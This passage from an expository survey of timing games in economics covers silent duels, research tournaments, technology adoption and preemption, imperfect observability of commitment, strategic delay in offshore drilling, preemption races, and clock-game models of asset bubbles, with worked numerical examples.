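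Whether one-sided secrecy helps thus depends on whether a competitor who has failed still cares about the rival's result. Alpern and Howard mention an early example from Karlin, in which two publishers each decide when to offer an author a contract. Each wants to be first, but an offer made too early fails. A publisher that only wants the book is in a contest, because it gains nothing when the author also turns down its competitor. A publisher that mainly wants to keep the book from its competitor is closer to being in a duel.

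*A game of timing which shifts stochastically from a noisy version* (1990) considers a contest in which both guns start noisy and become silent at a random time. It continues earlier work on the opposite change. This game has equilibria, but if the switch comes at a fixed date, the paper derives one only in special cases.

### Many rivals

Alpern and Howard combine the duel and the contest in one model of a research tournament. Each of $n$ equally skilled entrants makes one secret attempt, and the hardest problem solved wins a prize of 1. If everyone fails, each gets $c$, a reward the organiser might choose. With two entrants and $c = 1/2$, this is the silent duel, and with $c = 0$ it is a contest that pays nothing for failure.

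In this setting an early shot is an attempt at a hard problem. An attempt at the hardest problem anyone would try, if it succeeds, is certain to win. An attempt at the easiest problem is certain to succeed, but wins only if all the other entrants have failed. In equilibrium both must give the same expected payoff, which Alpern and Howard call $v$. If $P$ is the probability that an entrant fails, the easy problem gives

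$$v = P^{\,n-1}.$$

The expected payments to all entrants must also add up to what the organiser pays out, which is 1 if anyone succeeds and $nc$ if nobody does:

$$nv = 1 - P^n + ncP^n.$$

These two equations determine $P$ and $v$. If the entrants share the prize when all fail, so that $c = 1/n$, then $v = 1/n$ and firing starts at accuracy $1/(n + 1)$. With no prize for failure, firing starts at accuracy $v$, because an entrant who makes the earliest attempt wins the prize only by succeeding. In that case, $v = \sqrt{2} - 1$ for two entrants, and a computer can solve the equations for more.

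| Number of entrants | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy, prize shared if all fail | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Starting accuracy, no prize for failure | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chance that a given entrant fails, no prize for failure | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Chance that all entrants fail, no prize for failure | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

More rivals mean earlier attempts because more entrants share a single prize. If failure earns nothing, each of $n$ identical entrants can expect at most $1/n$ of the prize. If nobody fired until accuracy was well above $1/n$, an entrant could fire just before the others and win with a probability higher than $1/n$. The first attempts must therefore come when accuracy is $1/n$ or lower. Waiting also becomes less attractive as the number of rivals grows, since a late, safe attempt wins only if every rival has failed.

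Entrants are bolder if they share the prize when all of them fail, because they lose less by missing. The effect is clear with two entrants but almost gone with ten, because it is rare for all of them to fail and each share is small.

A larger field is bad for each entrant but good for the organiser. With ten entrants instead of two and no prize for failure, each entrant is nearly twice as likely to fail, but the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 83% to 93%. The winner also tends to solve a harder problem. The average difficulty of the best solution rises from 0.34 to 0.71, where difficulty is the chance of failing at a problem and a tournament without a winner counts as zero. These figures assume that a failed attempt harms only the entrant who makes it.

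## 1981–1985: adopting a technology on a fixed date or in answer to a rival

A firm that delays adopting a new technology usually pays a lower price, much as a duelist who waits gets a better chance of hitting, but it gives up the extra profit the technology would have brought in the meantime. The basic oxygen furnace, a steelmaking breakthrough that dates from 1949, shows how long the wait can be. According to Hoppe's (2002) survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, the first major US producer to install one waited until 1964, and four years later only 12% of US steel capacity used it.

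Two models from the 1980s, with almost identical markets, describe rival firms deciding when to adopt a technology. In the first, each firm fixes its adoption date at the start, and in the second, each can see the other adopt and respond.

### Committing to a date

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considers two identical firms that learn of a cost-reducing innovation at the same time. As soon as they learn of it, both choose an adoption date that they cannot change later. A firm that adopts takes business from the other, and the first to adopt gains more from adopting than the second. The cost of adopting is too high at first for either firm to want the technology, but it falls at a slowing rate until both want it.

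Suppose each of two firms earns nothing before it adopts, 10 a year while it is the only adopter, and 4 a year once both have adopted. The interest rate is 5%, and adopting in year $t$ costs $200e^{-0.1t}$, or $200e^{-0.15t}$ discounted to year 0.

A firm that waits a moment longer loses the profit of that moment but benefits from the fall in the discounted cost, which is $30e^{-0.15t}$ per year. The best date is the one at which the two are equal. For a firm that will be the sole adopter at first, this gives

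$$10e^{-0.05t_1} = 30e^{-0.15t_1}, \qquad t_1 = 10\ln 3 \approx 11.0,$$

and for a firm whose rival has already adopted,

$$4e^{-0.05t_2} = 30e^{-0.15t_2}, \qquad t_2 = 10\ln 7.5 \approx 20.1.$$

The first adopter earns 10 a year between these dates and 4 a year from then on. Its discounted payoff is

$$\frac{10}{0.05}\left(e^{-0.05t_1} - e^{-0.05t_2}\right) + \frac{4}{0.05}e^{-0.05t_2} - 200e^{-0.15t_1} = 42.44 + 29.21 - 38.49 \approx 33.2.$$

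The second adopter's payoff is $29.21 - 9.74$, or about 19.5.

The second firm would prefer to be first, but it cannot take its rival's place by adopting just before year 11. The rival would still adopt in year 11 as planned, so the second firm would have paid 67 for a technology that brings in 4 a year almost from the start. Its discounted payoff would be only 7.7, so it does better to wait until year 20. The two identical firms thus adopt nine years apart and earn different amounts, and the model does not determine which goes first.

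A companion paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981), extends the result to many firms, which adopt one after another even though they are identical and know exactly what the technology is worth. A technology can therefore spread gradually even if no firm is better informed or better managed than the others.

### Responding to a rival

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, drop the assumption that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts and can choose its own date in response. In the example, a firm whose rival adopts early will wait until year 20.1, the best date for a second adopter.

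This response makes it worthwhile to go first. A firm that adopts just before year 11 now earns about 33.2 instead of 7.7, because the rival that had planned to adopt in year 11 sees that it is too late to be first and waits another nine years. But the rival can work this out too, and would rather adopt slightly earlier still. Each firm has a reason to adopt before any date at which the leader would earn more than the follower. Since the technology costs more at earlier dates, the firms stop moving earlier at the first date at which the leader and the follower earn the same.

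To find that date, write $x = e^{-0.05t}$ for the discount factor at the leader's date and $x_2 = 0.365$ for the discount factor in year 20.1. The two payoffs are

$$L = 200(x - x_2) + 80x_2 - 200x^3, \qquad F = 80x_2 - 200x_2^3.$$

Setting them equal and dividing by $200(x - x_2)$ leaves

$$x^2 + x\,x_2 + x_2^2 = 1,$$

which gives $x = 0.766$ and $t \approx 5.3$. The first firm adopts in year 5.3 and the second in year 20.1, and both earn about 19.5.

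The leader is now alone in the market for almost 15 years instead of nine. But it pays 117 for the technology instead of 67, which cancels its whole advantage over the follower. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation. The two firms together earn 38.9, compared with 52.6 when they fixed their dates in advance. These figures include only the firms' profits, so customers might still benefit from the earlier adoption.

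Hoppe reports one piece of evidence that firms adopt preemptively. The economist David Genesove studied whether US daily newspapers bought offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than papers elsewhere. This is consistent with the threat of a rival speeding up adoption, though towns that had lost a paper may have differed in other ways.

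Payoffs don't always equalise. Hoppe describes a related model in which a new product improves for as long as firms delay its launch. If the improvement costs the firms little, they race to be first and end up with equal payoffs. If they must spend heavily on research throughout the delay, they play a waiting game in which the second firm to launch does better.

### Which firm goes first

In year 5.3 both firms are indifferent between leading and following, but exactly one of them has to adopt. If both adopted, each would lose about 29. If neither did, leading would soon become more attractive, so a firm is willing to adopt in year 5.3 only if its rival would otherwise adopt immediately afterwards.

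This is easy to express if firms can act only on certain dates, such as the first of each month, because there is always a next date. In continuous time there is no next date. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) explains why an ordinary mixed strategy doesn't solve the problem. To discourage a firm from waiting, its rival would have to adopt at the rate $L'(t)/(L(t) - F(t))$, where $L(t)$ and $F(t)$ are the leader and follower payoffs at date $t$. Close to year 5.3, the denominator approaches zero and the rate grows so fast that each firm would adopt in year 5.3 with certainty, so both would adopt at the same time.

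Fudenberg and Tirole therefore let firms randomise in another way. At each date a firm has a probability $\alpha$ of adopting, and the outcome is the same as if both firms drew again and again, with no time passing, until at least one of them adopted. A firm that adopts gets the leader's payoff if the rival does not adopt in the same draw, and the lower joint payoff $M$ if it does. A firm that holds back becomes the follower almost at once. It is indifferent when

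$$(1 - \alpha)L + \alpha M = F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha = \frac{L - F}{L - M}.$$

Suppose that, contrary to the equilibrium, neither firm has adopted by year 8. Leading is then worth 30.0, following 19.5 and adopting together −6.6, so $\alpha$ is 0.29. There is a 17% chance that both firms adopt at once and lose money. At year 5.3, $\alpha$ is zero, so there is no risk that both adopt at once, and each firm is equally likely to be first.

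Fudenberg and Tirole justified this device only with a simpler example. Steg supplied the missing justification by restricting the firms to a grid of dates. For any grid, there is exactly one equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy, and it approaches the continuous-time equilibrium as the dates move closer together. Other equilibria, in which the firms take turns being ready to adopt, need not converge as the grid becomes finer.

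Much applied work avoids the difficulty by assuming that a coin toss decides which firm goes first if both try to. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, object that the risk of both firms investing at the same time is one of the main features of such situations. They extend Fudenberg and Tirole's method to markets where future payoffs are uncertain.

### Waiting together

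Firms may also adopt later when they can see each other's moves. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting a rival is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date.

This cannot happen in the example so far, because firms that have not adopted have no profit to protect. Suppose instead that each firm earns 3 a year until one adopts, after which the other earns nothing until it adopts too. The race described above is still an equilibrium. The first firm still adopts in year 5.3, because the leader and the follower both earn the 3 a year before then, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. Each firm earns 33.5 in total.

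If both firms wait and adopt together in year 34, however, each earns 62.4. A firm that adopted earlier would do best in year 14.6, but its rival would see this and follow in year 20.1, leaving the first firm with 61.3. If a firm adopted between years 20.1 and 34, its rival would follow at once and both would have adopted too soon. So neither firm gains by adopting before year 34.

For the firms to settle on a common adoption date, adopting together at the best joint date must pay at least as much as adopting first at the best date for doing so. In the example, this requires a profit before adoption of at least about 2.8 a year. With a profit of 3, the firms can settle on any common date between years 25.6 and 34.

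The agreement would fail if the firms had fixed their dates in advance. A firm that expected its rival to adopt in year 34 whatever happened could adopt in year 14.6, have the market to itself for 19 years and earn 83.2. Reinganum's model therefore has no equilibrium in which firms adopt together.

| | First adoption | Second adoption | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
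| **No profit before adoption** | | | | |
| Fixed dates | 11.0 | 20.1 | 33.2 | 19.5 |
| Visible moves | 5.3 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| **Profit of 3 a year until someone adopts** | | | | |
| Fixed dates | 14.6 | 20.1 | 61.3 | 50.5 |
| Visible moves, race | 5.3 | 20.1 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Visible moves, latest joint date | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

In the second market, visible moves can speed up or delay adoption, depending on which equilibrium the firms expect. Both firms prefer to wait, but a firm that expects a race has to join it. Steg also found equilibria in between, which Fudenberg and Tirole had missed. In these, the firms aim for a late joint date, but from some earlier point each believes that the other may adopt at any moment with a small probability. That risk cancels the gain from waiting for a better moment to lead, and both firms can end up earning much less than if they had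 waited without fearing that the other would adopt early.

### When a fixed date can stand for a secret one

Reinganum's firms commit to their adoption dates at the start and cannot respond to a rival's move, so the move has the same effect on them as a silent one. Hoppe therefore treats this commitment as equivalent to an infinitely long delay before a firm learns what its rival has done.

The equivalence holds in the first market in the table. A firm that has not adopted earns nothing there whether or not its rival has, so it cannot tell from its own profits whether the rival has adopted. In the second market, such a firm's profit would drop from 3 a year to zero on the day its rival adopted, revealing the adoption even if the rival hid the new machines. The fixed-date equilibrium would then require a real commitment, such as a construction contract that the firm cannot cancel.

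Secrecy also makes it harder to settle who goes first. In Reinganum's equilibrium, one firm must expect to be second and plan accordingly, but identical firms that conceal their plans have no obvious way to agree on this. They could instead each choose a date at random, like the players in a silent duel. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that the rival has adopted by year $t$. An adopter's expected profit at that moment is $10 - 6G(t)$ a year, and a firm is indifferent between dates if

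$$\bigl(10 - 6G(t)\bigr)e^{-0.05t} = 30e^{-0.15t}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad G(t) = \frac{5 - 15e^{-0.1t}}{3}.$$

This probability rises from zero in year 11.0 to one in year 20.1, so the firms randomise over the period between Reinganum's two dates. The first adoption comes in year 13.4 on average. Each firm's expected payoff is 19.5, because a firm that waits until year 20.1 is sure to be second, and every other date in the period must give the same expected payoff.

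In this market, secrecy delays the first adoption by about eight years compared with visible moves, but does not raise the firms' profits. The extra profit in Reinganum's equilibrium comes from the second firm accepting that it will adopt second and not competing to go first.

A firm that had adopted in secret would also want its rival to find out. If it adopted in year 11 and could prove it, its rival would wait until year 20.1, and the first firm's payoff would rise from 19.5 to 33.2. In the duel, by contrast, a player who has fired and missed wants to hide it. Secrecy therefore lasts only if firms cannot prove that they have adopted or have some other reason to conceal it. Proof makes no difference if firms have committed to their dates.

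Firms might prefer to commit to an entry date. In a 2025 article, the economist Sun compared market entry with fixed dates, with visible moves and with a mixture of the two, then let the firms decide whether to commit. In one version of that game, they end up fixing their dates.

Many real delays in observing a rival's progress are neither zero nor infinite. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes drive its rival out of a race, since the rival knows that the leader will respond to any attempt to catch up. This depends on whether the rival can leapfrog the leader. Such a delay gives the rival a chance to do so, because it can catch up before the leader notices.

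### When observation is unreliable

Going first is valuable in Fudenberg and Tirole's model because the rival sees it and holds back. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that this advantage disappears completely if there is any chance, however small, that the rival observes the move incorrectly.

His example concerns how much to produce instead of when to act. One firm, the leader, chooses a large or a normal output. The other then chooses a small or a normal output. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

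| | Follower chooses small | Follower chooses normal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses large | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader chooses normal | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, it answers large with small and normal with normal. The leader therefore chooses large and earns 2.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1% of the time. If it is sure that the leader chooses large, it will treat any sign of a normal output as a mistake and still choose small. But then the leader can choose normal and earn 3, so the follower cannot be sure. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both choose normal and the follower ignores what it sees. The leader earns 1, the same as if its choice were invisible.

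In their reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) argued that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses large 99% of the time. When the follower sees a normal output, the observation is equally likely to be correct or mistaken, so the follower is willing to randomise. It chooses small about 49% of the time, which keeps the leader indifferent. The leader earns 1.99 on average, so a 1% error rate barely reduces its payoff. With a 10% error rate it still earns 1.88.

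Theory alone hasn't settled which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection rule that picks the equilibrium that favours the leader. Oechssler and Schlag studied several processes by which populations of players might learn or imitate, and found that most of these processes can lead to Bagwell's equilibrium, often as the only long-run outcome.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students, with 20 pairs at each level of error. With a 1% error rate, 13 of the 20 leaders made the bold choice in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, 7 did so in the first round and 14 in the fifth. The early rounds at 10% look somewhat like Bagwell's prediction, but players moved away from it as they gained experience. The experiment had only five rounds and used a game much simpler than a market, but it is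 evidence against the claim that a little unreliability destroys the first mover's advantage in practice.

The same logic applies if observation is accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first move leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if that move were invisible. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to make the expected move. This result also weakens if players are not fully rational.

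The kind of error also matters. In Bagwell's example, the follower may mistake a normal output for a large one, so seeing a large output doesn't prove that the leader chose it. Suppose instead that the follower sometimes misses a large output but never sees one that isn't there. When it sees a large output, it knows the leader chose one, and its best response is to give way. Bagwell's equilibrium then survives only if the follower can threaten to act against its own interest. With a 1% chance of a miss, the leader again earns about 1.99. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) also recovers a first-mover advantage for firms that can choose any level of output, under a condition on the size of the errors, when each signal can come only from outputs close to the one it indicates. Technology adoption often resembles the second case, since a competitor may overlook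 a new product but will rarely see one that doesn't exist.

### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Tirole warned that payoffs need not be equal when more than two firms compete. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) showed that payoffs are equal for any number of firms if a firm's profit before it adopts doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. It also showed that several firms may adopt at the same moment, even though each adoption makes the technology less profitable for the next firm.

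They work backwards from the last firm, which has nobody left to preempt and adopts on the date that suits it best. For each earlier place in the order, they calculate when a firm would adopt if it could keep the profit of that place forever. If the next firm adopts by then, the two adopt together. Otherwise, the earlier firm adopts on the date that makes its payoff equal to the next firm's.

With the same costs and interest rate as before, suppose there are three firms that earn no profit before they adopt. A sole adopter earns 10 a year, and each of three adopters earns 4. If two adopters earn 6 each, the firms adopt in years 9.3, 12.9 and 20.1. If two adopters earn 8 each, two firms adopt in year 8.5 and the third in year 20.1. Each firm earns 19.5 in both cases.

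The higher profit makes second place more attractive, so firms race for it earlier, in year 8.5 instead of year 12.9. A sole adopter that faced no competition would choose year 11. To have the market to itself, a firm would now have to adopt before year 8.5, at a higher price, and the profit from that short time alone would not repay the cost, so firms no longer have a reason to race for first place. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's own example, where a sole adopter earns 440 and each of three adopters earns 150, the first two firms adopt together if two adopters earn at least about 280 each.

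Bursts of adoption are common in real industries. Studies of cash machines in banks, optical scanners in grocery stores and computer-controlled machine tools have found that one firm's adoption speeds up others'. Many economists took this as a sign that firms learn from each other's experience or benefit from each other's adoption. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model, firms have nothing to learn and lose profit whenever a rival adopts, yet they can still adopt in bursts, so a burst alone does not show that firms are learning from one another.

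## 1989–1996: waiting to learn from a rival's investment

The firms in the adoption models knew what the technology was worth, so they learned nothing about its value from a rival's move. If the value is uncertain, as it was for the two oil companies with neighbouring plots, each firm may wait to learn from another's investment for free. Economists call this strategic delay, and it counteracts the incentive to preempt a rival.

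Suppose two firms can each invest in the same kind of project. It pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the outcome is the same for both. The firms know these odds and do not compete for customers. A payoff one period from now is worth 0.9 times as much as a payoff today. If one firm invests, both see the result before the next period.

A firm that invests now expects $V = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A firm that has seen the other's result invests only if it was good, so it expects $W = 0.6$. Going second is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ today, but if both firms wait, they lose time and learn nothing. This is a war of attrition. Let $q$ be the probability that a firm invests in a given period if neither has done so yet, and $\beta$ the discount factor of 0.9. A firm is indifferent between investing and waiting when

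$$V = \beta\,[\,qW + (1 - q)V\,], \qquad \text{or} \qquad q = \frac{(1-\beta)V}{\beta(W - V)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 0.056.$$

Each firm invests with a probability of about 5.6% per period, so the first investment comes after about eight periods of waiting on average. Each firm's expected payoff is only 0.2, the same as if results stayed hidden and both firms invested at once because they had no reason to wait. Public results prevent some waste, because a bad project nearly always costs only one firm its money, but the loss from delay cancels out the whole saving.

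Faster news would delay the first investment further. If periods were a tenth as long and firms discounted time at the same rate, the first investment would come after about 9.4 of the original periods, because going second would be slightly more attractive. The firms would do better if they agreed on who would invest first. The leader would then get 0.2 and the follower 0.54, but each firm would want to be the follower.

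### Drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, tested this kind of model on oil and gas leases off Texas and Louisiana. Neighbouring tracts there often have similar geology. A well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only about half of the explored tracts ever produced oil or gas. A firm that had not begun exploring within five years lost its lease.

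Because of the deadline, firms have nothing left to wait for in the last period, so every firm that still expects a profit drills then. Drilling a well takes about three months, so a lease lasts 20 periods. For two neighbouring tracts with typical values, Hendricks and Porter put $q$ at roughly 5% a quarter and the chance that both firms wait until the last quarter at 15%.

Their data cover 2,255 leases sold between 1954 and 1979. They grouped tracts sold in the same year and area, since the owners of those tracts could learn from each other. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of still undrilled tracts that firms drilled in each year of the lease.

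| Year of lease | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to 10 tracts | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| Groups of more than 20 tracts | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Firms drilled the most promising tracts early. The drilling rate then fell, but rose steeply as the leases ran out and peaked in the final quarter. The tracts drilled in the last year were less likely to produce and yielded less when they did. Firms never explored about a quarter of the tracts, although they had paid millions of dollars for many of them.

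A late rush could have other causes. Real oil and gas prices barely changed for most of the period, so firms were probably not waiting for prices to rise. *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) points out that firms with only one or two leases in an area delayed in much the same way, so the delay probably didn't come from firms drilling their own tracts one by one and learning as they went. The pattern is also similar in small and large groups, whereas coordinated drilling would have ended sooner in small ones. In the smallest groups, though, drilling often stopped before the fifth year, and Hendricks and Porter think those firms may have coordinated.

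The evidence that firms learned from their neighbours' wells is weaker. A firm's own bid for a tract strongly predicted drilling in the first year but did not predict it at all by the last, which fits the idea that newer information had replaced it. Firms also drilled more where others had drilled, but the number of successful wells nearby mattered less than expected. Hendricks and Porter suggest that firms may have seen a rival's rig long before they knew what the drilling had found.

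The firms did not agree on who should drill first because they interpreted the same seismic data differently and would have struggled to agree on how to share the costs and gains. Explaining their interpretations could also have lost them an advantage in the next auction.

If results were secret, firms would have no reason to wait, but they would repeat each other's failures. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimated both effects for the North Sea between 1964 and 1990. Firms had a 64% chance of learning the result of a rival's well. In simulations, removing the incentive to wait brings exploration forward by about a year and a half and raises the industry's surplus by 52%. Letting firms see every result, while holding that incentive fixed, raises the surplus by 24%.

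UK rules kept well data confidential for about five years, and Hodgson found that either a longer or a shorter period would have been better. Of the policies he simulated, immediate publication gave the largest gain, at 28%, but 7.5 years did better than slightly shorter or longer periods. Shortening the confidentiality period slightly can therefore make outcomes worse, even when immediate publication would be best.

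### When inaction is bad news

In the two-firm example, both firms know the same things, so a firm learns nothing about the project from its rival's failure to invest. It can learn something if each firm has private information. In Hendricks and Kovenock's model, two firms with neighbouring leases each have a private seismic report and two periods in which to drill. The result of any well is public. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm drills in the first period if its report is better than a certain threshold. If neither firm does, the threshold is lower in the second period.

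This can lead to too much drilling or too little. Two firms with strong reports may drill at the same time, when one should have waited for the other's result. A firm with a strong report may also drill when its neighbour's report is so poor that the two together would not have justified a well. If both reports are middling, both firms wait. Each becomes more pessimistic when it sees the other wait, because a firm with a terrible report would have done the same. Both may then let their leases expire, even though the two reports together would have justified a well. Hendricks and Kovenock expect this to be common, because most tracts contain no oil and firms start out pessimistic.

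Bargaining solves only part of the problem, because a firm that wants to buy its neighbour's lease cheaply has no reason to reveal that its own report is encouraging.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study the same difficulty with many firms. Some of the firms have an opportunity to invest, and each firm knows only whether it has one itself. The more firms that have one, the better the returns are likely to be. Firms can learn only from how many others invest in each period, because they don't see how the investments turn out. One firm's investment has no effect on another's profit.

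A firm with an opportunity compares investing now with waiting one period to see what the others do. If it expects a loss, it doesn't invest. If it is so confident that even perfect information would not be worth a period's delay, it invests at once. In between, it invests with the probability that makes investing now and waiting equally good.

In an example with a very large number of firms, business conditions are good or bad with equal probability. An opportunity to invest reaches 60% of firms in good conditions and 40% in bad ones. Investing pays +1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, and the discount factor is again 0.9. A firm with an opportunity therefore thinks conditions are good with probability 0.6 and expects a payoff of 0.2 from investing, as before.

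In equilibrium, an average of only 1.9 firms invest in the first period if conditions are good, and 1.2 if conditions are bad. These averages are the same for ten thousand firms as for a million. If many more invested, firms could learn so much from the number investing that every firm would rather wait. Chamley and Gale found that beyond some point, additional players only add to the number who delay.

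There is a 16% chance that nobody invests in the first period even though conditions are good. If that happens, the firms that waited lower their estimate of the probability of good conditions to about 45%, and none of them will invest. No new information then arrives, so investment stops for good. If enough firms invest to raise that probability above 10/11, all the others with an opportunity follow at once. A period of low investment therefore ends in either a surge or a collapse.

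Quick reactions make a collapse more likely. If firms could respond to each other almost instantly, the chance that nobody invests in the first period when conditions are good would be about 30% instead of 16%, and many periods would pass in a short time. With a discount factor of one third or less, every firm with an opportunity would invest immediately and there would be no collapse.

A firm's expected profit is again what it would be if no firm could see another's investment. Ohio State University's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, a set of lecture notes on the article, explains that patient firms in a large economy almost never invest when returns are bad, because they wait until they are nearly sure. However, they can still fail to invest when returns are good.

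### Entry that reveals what the entrant knows

The firms in these models lose nothing if others copy them. *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry* (Rasmusen and Yoon, 2010) considers two firms that compete. Each must enter one of two markets, one large and one small, now or a period later. One firm has a private signal of which market is large, and the other knows only how accurate that signal is. Each firm can see the other enter, but profits come too late for the other firm to learn from them.

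Suppose a firm alone in the large market earns 3, a firm alone in the small market earns 1, and two firms in the same market split its value equally. If the informed firm's indication of which market is large is right 80% of the time, a rival that sees it enter one market does better to take the other. The informed firm then has its market to itself and expects 2.6. If the indication is right 90% of the time, the rival does better to follow it into the same market, and the informed firm expects only 1.4. It can expect 2.1 by waiting until the rival can no longer copy it. The rival also waits, hoping to learn from the informed firm's choice, but learns nothing. In this example, following becomes the rival's better choice when the accuracy exceeds about 83%.

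Better information can thus leave the informed firm worse off, if it would otherwise have entered first. Rasmusen and Yoon conclude that a firm might choose to know less even if information were free. They also show that making delay costly can benefit the two firms jointly, because it discourages them from putting off entry to avoid being imitated.

### The winner's curse in a race

When only the first firm to invest can profit, a firm that waits to learn more risks being preempted. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models two competitors considering the same project. If the project is bad, each may privately discover this while waiting, and then drops out. A competitor that finds nothing grows more confident that the project is good, but can never be certain.

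When discoveries are private, a firm that can invest first should ask why its rival hasn't already done so. The rival may still be waiting, or it may have seen bad news and quietly given up. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value, and it gives firms a reason to wait for more evidence of their own.

The parameters that Bobtcheff and colleagues use for a graph show the size of the effect. The project is good with probability 0.5, costs 0.7 and pays 1 if it is good, so a firm has to be 70% confident to break even. If the project is bad, each firm finds out at a rate of 0.8 a year. With public discoveries, a firm benefits from both searches and reaches 70% when

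$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5e^{-1.6t}} = 0.7, \qquad t \approx 0.53 \text{ years}.$$

Preemption leads both firms to plan to invest then. With private discoveries, the exponent is $-0.8t$, and a firm that considers only its own search reaches 70% confidence after 1.06 years. But the two firms cannot both plan to invest on that date, because the one that got to invest would have to allow for the chance that its rival had dropped out, which would lower its confidence to about 60%. Instead, they choose dates at random from 1.06 years onwards. If the project is good, the median date of the first investment is 1.34 years.

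Some of this delay comes from having less information. If discoveries were public but each firm searched at half the speed, both would invest at 1.06 years, so the delay beyond that comes from the winner's curse alone.

Firms expect zero profit in either case, because competition pushes them to invest as soon as they can break even. They also invest in the same share of bad projects, about 43% with these numbers. Firms have better information when discoveries are public, but they respond by investing sooner. The revised version, *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025), concludes that disclosure does not affect welfare if the firms are alike and the winner takes everything.

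That result counts only the firms' own gains and losses. A drug that turns out to be harmful also hurts patients and insurers, and the 2021 version shows that a planner who gives such failures more weight than the firms do prefers private discoveries. If a firm breaks even by investing at 70% confidence, the same investment is an expected loss for society, so society is better off if the firm invests later. A planner who gives more weight to successes prefers public discoveries for the opposite reason.

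The 2025 version also finds that when firms differ in how much they disclose, a firm known to disclose less has an advantage in the race, and that welfare is highest when the firms differ most. Rules that push every firm to disclose more can therefore backfire, especially when the loser gets little. If firms choose how much to disclose, a moderate subsidy works best, because a very large or very small one leads them all to make the same choice.

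## 2003–2010: clock games, where players learn at different times that the moment has come

Firms in the drilling and investment models waited to find out whether a project was worth doing. In other situations, everyone knows that a good moment to act will come, and players learn one after another that it has arrived. A player who learns this can profit by acting, but doesn't know how many rivals found out earlier.

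Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, used this idea to explain why a stock can keep rising even though professional traders know it is overpriced. They quote Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran a fund for the investor George Soros and held on to internet stocks too long: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

### Riding a bubble

In the model, overconfident investors keep pushing up a share price. Good news justifies the rise at first, but from a random date $t_0$ the price grows faster than the true value. Professional traders notice this one after another, at a steady rate, over a period of length $\eta$ called the window of awareness. None knows their place in the order. The price falls to the true value once a fraction $\kappa$ of the professionals have sold. Until then, no trader notices the others selling, so each sale is a silent move.

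A trader who holds the stock a little longer gains the extra growth, at a rate $g$, but risks losing the overpriced part of the price, a share $\beta$, in a crash. Let $h$ be the hazard rate, the chance per period that the price crashes now if it hasn't already. The trader should sell when

$$h\beta = g.$$

Suppose all traders wait equally long after noticing. A trader who is about to sell can infer that less than the critical fraction noticed earlier, since otherwise the price would already have crashed. The date $t_0$ therefore lies at most $\eta\kappa$ periods before the trader noticed. If $t_0$ arrives with a constant probability $\lambda$ per period, the hazard rate at that point is

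$$h = \frac{\lambda}{1 - e^{-\lambda\eta\kappa}}.$$

In one example, the extra growth rate is 2% per period, $t_0$ has a 1% chance of arriving each period, traders notice the problem over a window of 90 periods, and the crash comes once half of them have sold. The hazard rate is then 2.76%, so traders sell when a crash would cost them 72% of the price. The crash comes 64.5 periods after $t_0$, almost 20 periods after half the traders have noticed the problem. If a crash required 70% of traders to sell, it would come about 137 periods after $t_0$, although every trader would have known of the problem 90 periods after $t_0$.

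Lecture notes by Levin (2006), also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, explain that no bubble could grow if all the traders knew $t_0$, because each would want to sell just before the others, which would bring their sales forward all the way to $t_0$. When traders notice at different times, the same incentive brings sales forward only part of the way, because an earlier crash would come when the stock was less overpriced. Being caught in it would cost less, so traders would be more willing to risk it.

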